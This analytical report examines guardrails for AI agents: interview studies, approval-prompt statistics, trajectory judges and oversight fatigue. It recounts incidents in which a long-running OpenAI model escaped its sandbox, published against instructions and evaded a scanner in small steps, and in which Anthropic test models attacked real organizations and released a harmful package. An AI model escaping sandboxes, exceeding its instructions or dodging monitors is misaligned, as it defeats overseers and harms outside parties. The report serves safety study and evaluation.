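All the interviewed teams that used a model as a grader paired it with human review. The model gives each answer a confidence score, and low-scoring answers go to an expert. The teams also send experts a random sample of the high-scoring answers so they can find errors the model scored with high confidence.

### Security by leaving things out

The interviewed teams put the quality of their agents' work ahead of security and mostly handled security by limiting what the agents could do. Six teams gave their agents read-only access. Three ran theirs in a sandbox or simulated environment, and one put a layer of restricted functions between the agent and its production tools. Another gave the agent its user's permissions, but found that the agent could get around them when tools and documents had conflicting permissions.

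Pan and colleagues also cite their survey as evidence that security is a secondary concern, but this evidence is weak. Respondents ranked five broad categories of difficulty, and the category that includes resistance to attacks also covers software testing and connections to older systems, so teams could not report concern about attacks separately.

The sample has other limits. The researchers recruited through their professional networks, two industry events and a Berkeley course. Some companies don't let their staff give interviews, and the interviewed teams were mostly in the Americas. The main results leave out projects that never reached a pilot. If failed agents also ran for ten steps, short runs wouldn't explain why the others succeeded. Pan and colleagues ask readers to treat the results as qualitative evidence rather than fixed estimates of how common each practice is.

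### A different kind of convergence

These teams resemble one another more in giving the agent few choices than in using the same guardrails. The insurance agent, for example, looks up a patient's coverage, reviews medical necessity and identifies risks, always in that order. Anthropic would probably call this a workflow. Only one of the 20 teams let its agent explore freely, and it did so in a sandbox with strict automated tests.

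All the security measures described in the interviews are fixed limits, not runtime judges. The closest equivalent is the model that scores answers and sends doubtful ones to an expert, but it checks quality rather than security. The interviews took place before Anthropic and OpenAI released their judges, so a later study might find some in use.

The evidence therefore supports a modest version of the convergence claim, which is that companies across many industries limit what an agent can access and keep a person involved. The interviews also fit the idea that trajectory judges are mainly suited to agents that need more freedom, such as coding agents.

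Vorwerck reports that an engineer at Nuro, a self-driving technology company, had started building his own judge before auto mode was available. His prototype sent each pending action to a small model, which approved the routine 90% and passed anything sensitive to a person. This account is some evidence that customers see the need for a judge independently of the companies that sell one, though it comes from Anthropic's own publicity and the engineer already used Claude Code.

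Nuro, Gusto and Garner Health all kept other controls after adopting auto mode, in line with Anthropic's advice to use the judge as one layer among several. Nuro's engineers forbid the most dangerous commands outright. Gusto sends calls to outside tools through a separate checkpoint, and one of its cloud engineers reviews every call by hand when he works on production systems. At Garner Health, the platform engineering manager set auto mode not to approve messages to other people.

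### What changed in 2026

Newer surveys mostly cover developers who use coding agents, rather than teams that run agents for others, so they can't show whether the 68% or the 74% has changed. They do show how people use the products' controls.

Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers in August and September 2026 for *From Delegation to Action Approval*. About 63% required approval or a warning before risky actions, and 53% restricted the agent's access. Only 20% logged or audited what the agent did, although logging appears in three of the four published designs compared earlier. Users may never open the logs a product keeps, so a feature common in companies' designs may have little effect in practice.

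The researchers discarded most of the survey's 583 submissions for reasons such as duplicate answers or implausibly fast completion. They recruited respondents through social media, referrals and a paid survey service, and didn't aim for a representative sample. The answers are also self-reported, so they reflect what developers believe they do.

Usage logs avoid that last problem. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analyzes millions of interactions with Claude Code and with customers' own agents. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the longest uninterrupted stretches of work in Claude Code (the 99.9th percentile) grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes, while the median stayed near 45 seconds.

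Anthropic examined 998,481 tool calls made by customers' own agents. About 80% appeared to come from an agent with at least one safeguard, 73% appeared to have a person involved in some way, and 0.8% appeared irreversible. Software engineering accounted for nearly half of the calls. Pan and colleagues' similar figure of 74% is not comparable to the 73% here because it is a share of survey answers, not tool calls.

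Claude made these classifications, and Anthropic couldn't see safeguards outside the data it received. Even so, 0.8% of the sample is about 8,000 irreversible actions. Humans were involved in 67% of calls on the most complex tasks, compared with 87% on the simplest. Approving every step is much harder when a job has 300 steps than when it has three.

### Approval in Claude Code

In March 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Code users approved 93% of permission prompts, and in August it put the figure at 97%. But when Claude presented a plan for approval, users rejected it 39% of the time.

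Many actions no longer produce a prompt. By June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a standing rule that allows some shell commands, and that share was growing by about one percentage point a week. Anthropic adds that 5% allow any shell command and another 43% have rules for programs such as Python that are nearly as broad. The announcement's wording leaves unclear whether these last two figures are shares of all active users or only of users with rules. If they are shares of all active users, almost everyone with a standing rule has a very permissive one. If they are shares of users with rules, about 24% of all active users have such a rule.

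A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks turned off. The 97% figure covers only the prompts that remain after these exceptions, so it understates how much users allow without review.

Experienced users rely less on approval prompts. Anthropic found that people with fewer than 50 sessions approved all actions automatically in about 20% of sessions, while people with 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each action to stepping in when something goes wrong.

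That is plausible, but an interruption is a weak substitute for approval when an action can't be undone, because it may come after the action has run. Most interruptions also seem to have little to do with danger. In Anthropic's sample, people most often interrupted to give the agent missing technical context or a correction (32%), and next most often because it was slow, stuck or excessive (17%). Wu and colleagues found that 65% of developers stepped in because the agent had misunderstood the task, and 34% because it was about to run a risky command.

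### What an approval rate says about attention

A 97% approval rate sounds like evidence that users have stopped reading. It could also mean that 97% of requests were fine. Let $d$ be the share of prompts that are dangerous, $c$ the share of dangerous prompts that users catch, and $r$ the share of harmless prompts that they reject anyway, perhaps because they want the work done differently. The rejection rate is

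$$R = d\,c + (1-d)\,r$$

If one approval prompt in a thousand is for a dangerous command, a user who catches every dangerous command and rejects 2.9% of the harmless ones has a 3% rejection rate, the same as a user who catches none and rejects 3.0% of the harmless ones. At that frequency, catching every dangerous command rather than none lowers the approval rate by only a tenth of a percentage point.

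The rise from 93% to 97% is hard to interpret for the same reason. Users may have become less careful, or the agent may have proposed better commands. Standing rules should have pushed the approval rate down, since they remove routine prompts and leave a larger share worth rejecting. But the number of users grew quickly over this period, and Anthropic doesn't give the number of prompts behind either figure.

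The 39% rejection rate for plans shows that users don't approve everything, but it isn't a fair measure of how carefully they should read commands. People reject a plan because they prefer another approach, and doing so early takes little effort. A corrected plan may also lead to commands that need no correction, and users would then be right to approve more of them.

Researchers get better evidence of inattention by planting dangerous commands, as in the experiment where paid testers caught 13.6% of them, and by asking people directly. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 64% of developers said they often approved at least one type of action without close review. The figure was 61% among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code and 67% among the rest, a difference that chance could explain. Developers who read code carefully apparently don't bring the same care to commands,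 whose effects may never appear in the code.

Knowing about the risks didn't seem to help either. Of the developers who had heard of a security or privacy problem with agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who hadn't. The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, so it probably isn't just because heavy users hear of more problems and also approve more actions. Developers who gave agents more autonomy also tended to check the agents' requests less, and they didn't use more safeguards to make up for it.

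Unclear approval prompts are one cause of weak user review. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that weak user review contributed to 105. In 80 of those, the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt didn't make the command's effect clear (some reports involved both). A request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it authorizes whatever the script contains. Because the reports cover only failures, they can't be used to estimate how often automatic approval works well.

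*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) treats human attention as a limited resource. Someone asked to review five actions a day can be expected to answer carefully each time, but someone asked to review 500 will probably be clicking out of habit by the three-hundredth. A guardrail that escalates more actions may therefore stop fewer dangerous ones, even if each extra escalation is reasonable by itself.

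A standing rule meant to save attention records what a user wanted at one moment, which may have been to make the prompts stop. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed another 115. They found that the same person checks more or less closely depending on trust, time pressure and the importance of the task, and they recommend that tools not treat repeated approval as a stable preference.

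Rules written with more thought do not necessarily solve the problem either. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), Salerno and colleagues had 113 participants supervise a simulated day of agent actions. User-written policies blocked less overreach than either approval of each action or automated review. The policies referred difficult cases back to the people who wrote them, and those people explicitly approved most of the overreaching actions during the run.

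### A persistent model inside OpenAI

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 20, 2026) describes failures by an internal model trained to work on one problem for very long periods. OpenAI had given a limited number of staff access to the model and was monitoring their use of it.

In one internal evaluation, OpenAI had the model work on a public contest for training small language models efficiently and told it to post the results only to Slack. The model instead followed the contest's instructions, which asked participants to publish on GitHub, a public site for sharing code. A sandbox should have prevented this, but the model found a weakness in it after about an hour, whereas earlier models had given up.

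The sandbox had seemed adequate partly because no previous model had been persistent enough to get past it. Upgrading an agent may make an unchanged guardrail less effective, so the guardrail's past performance is poor evidence that it will work after the upgrade. OpenAI quickly withdrew the submission, but other contestants had already seen it and used the idea in their own entries.

In the other case, the model tried to recover solutions that other systems had submitted privately. A scanner blocked one attempt. The model then got past the scanner in steps that each looked acceptable, and stated openly that it was doing so. This resembles the shop's three refunds, except that the model was deliberately avoiding the check.

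According to OpenAI, pre-deployment evals missed this behavior, and the sandbox and the check on single actions failed. Limited access with monitoring worked, because staff noticed the problem and could pause the model before more people used it. OpenAI doesn't explain in the report how staff noticed the problem or how long it took.

Before restoring limited access, OpenAI wrote new evals based on the incidents, trained the model to remember instructions over longer runs, and gave users a better view of each session. It also added a trajectory judge, a monitor that reads the whole trajectory and can pause a session until the user has looked at it. Because OpenAI added the judge after its other protections for this model had failed, this case supports the design more strongly than a diagram in a product announcement would.

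The evidence that the new monitor works is still slight. OpenAI replayed a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved and found that the new safeguards caught "considerably more" of the unwanted actions. It gives no numbers or false-positive rate, and it notes that the model doesn't necessarily repeat the same behavior in a replay. Reviewers rated every miss as low severity. In one, the model issued a command that would have stopped every process it had permission to stop, but the command timed out. The timeout kept the outcome mild, and a severity score based on what the model attempted might have been higher.

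OpenAI says that it has seen no serious evasion of the safeguards in the several weeks since restoring access.

### Anthropic's tests that reached real organizations

Ten days later, Anthropic published *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). The incidents happened during pre-release tests, so they provide little evidence about how guardrails work for customers, but they show that a testing environment can fail like any other deployment.

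Anthropic gave Claude models simulated hacking exercises and told them they had no internet access. Because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the outside firm that helped run the tests, the models did have access. In six runs, models got into the systems of three real organizations, in most cases believing the systems were part of the exercise.

The main missing protection was network isolation. Nobody checked every path to the internet before the tests or monitored the logs during them. Anthropic had also left out the safeguards that accompany its public models, because the tests were meant to measure what the models could do without them. Anthropic argues that those safeguards would have blocked the behavior, but reports no test of this.

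The prompt was the only barrier left, and it made things worse by stating that nothing the models reached was real. When they found signs that their targets were real, Claude Opus 4.7 continued its attack, while Mythos 5 considered the possibility and talked itself out of it. The newest, an internal research model, stopped, but only after it had broken into one company's application. Anthropic cautions that three uncontrolled incidents can't establish that newer models behave better, and a model's decision to stop isn't a guardrail in any case.

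Mythos 5 published a harmful software package to a public registry. The registry's own security system removed it after about an hour, but by then the package had run on 15 real systems.

Anthropic discovered the incidents by searching old transcripts. It began the search on July 23, after OpenAI disclosed that its own models had escaped a test environment and reached Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The earliest incident dated from April. Anthropic had managed to contact two of the three affected organizations, and neither had noticed anything.

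### Failures nobody counted

Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs and found incidents in six, or about one in 23,500. That isn't a failure rate for Claude, because all the runs came from cybersecurity tests, most of which presumably gave the model no reason to look outside the exercise. The review may also have missed some cases. OpenAI doesn't say how many sessions its long-running model had completed, so its report gives no rate.

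If two companies have the same failure rate and only one reviews its transcripts, that company will find more incidents and appear less safe. In this case, the affected organizations could not have corrected that impression, since the two that Anthropic reached didn't know anything had happened. Anthropic's search also followed OpenAI's disclosure, so the two companies' reports are not independent discoveries of the same weakness.

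There is even less public evidence of guardrails succeeding. Anthropic describes three actions that auto mode blocked when its own staff used it: publishing an internal report on a public site, shutting down processes across about 2,000 computing units, and granting full administrative control when the user had asked for read-only access to billing. Anthropic chose these examples from an unknown number of blocks. The others may include some that prevented worse damage and some that stopped harmless actions.

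To make such reports comparable, companies would have to publish how many runs they had in a fixed period, how many of those they searched and how, and how many serious failures they found. They could also have people review a random sample of blocked actions and report how many would have caused harm.
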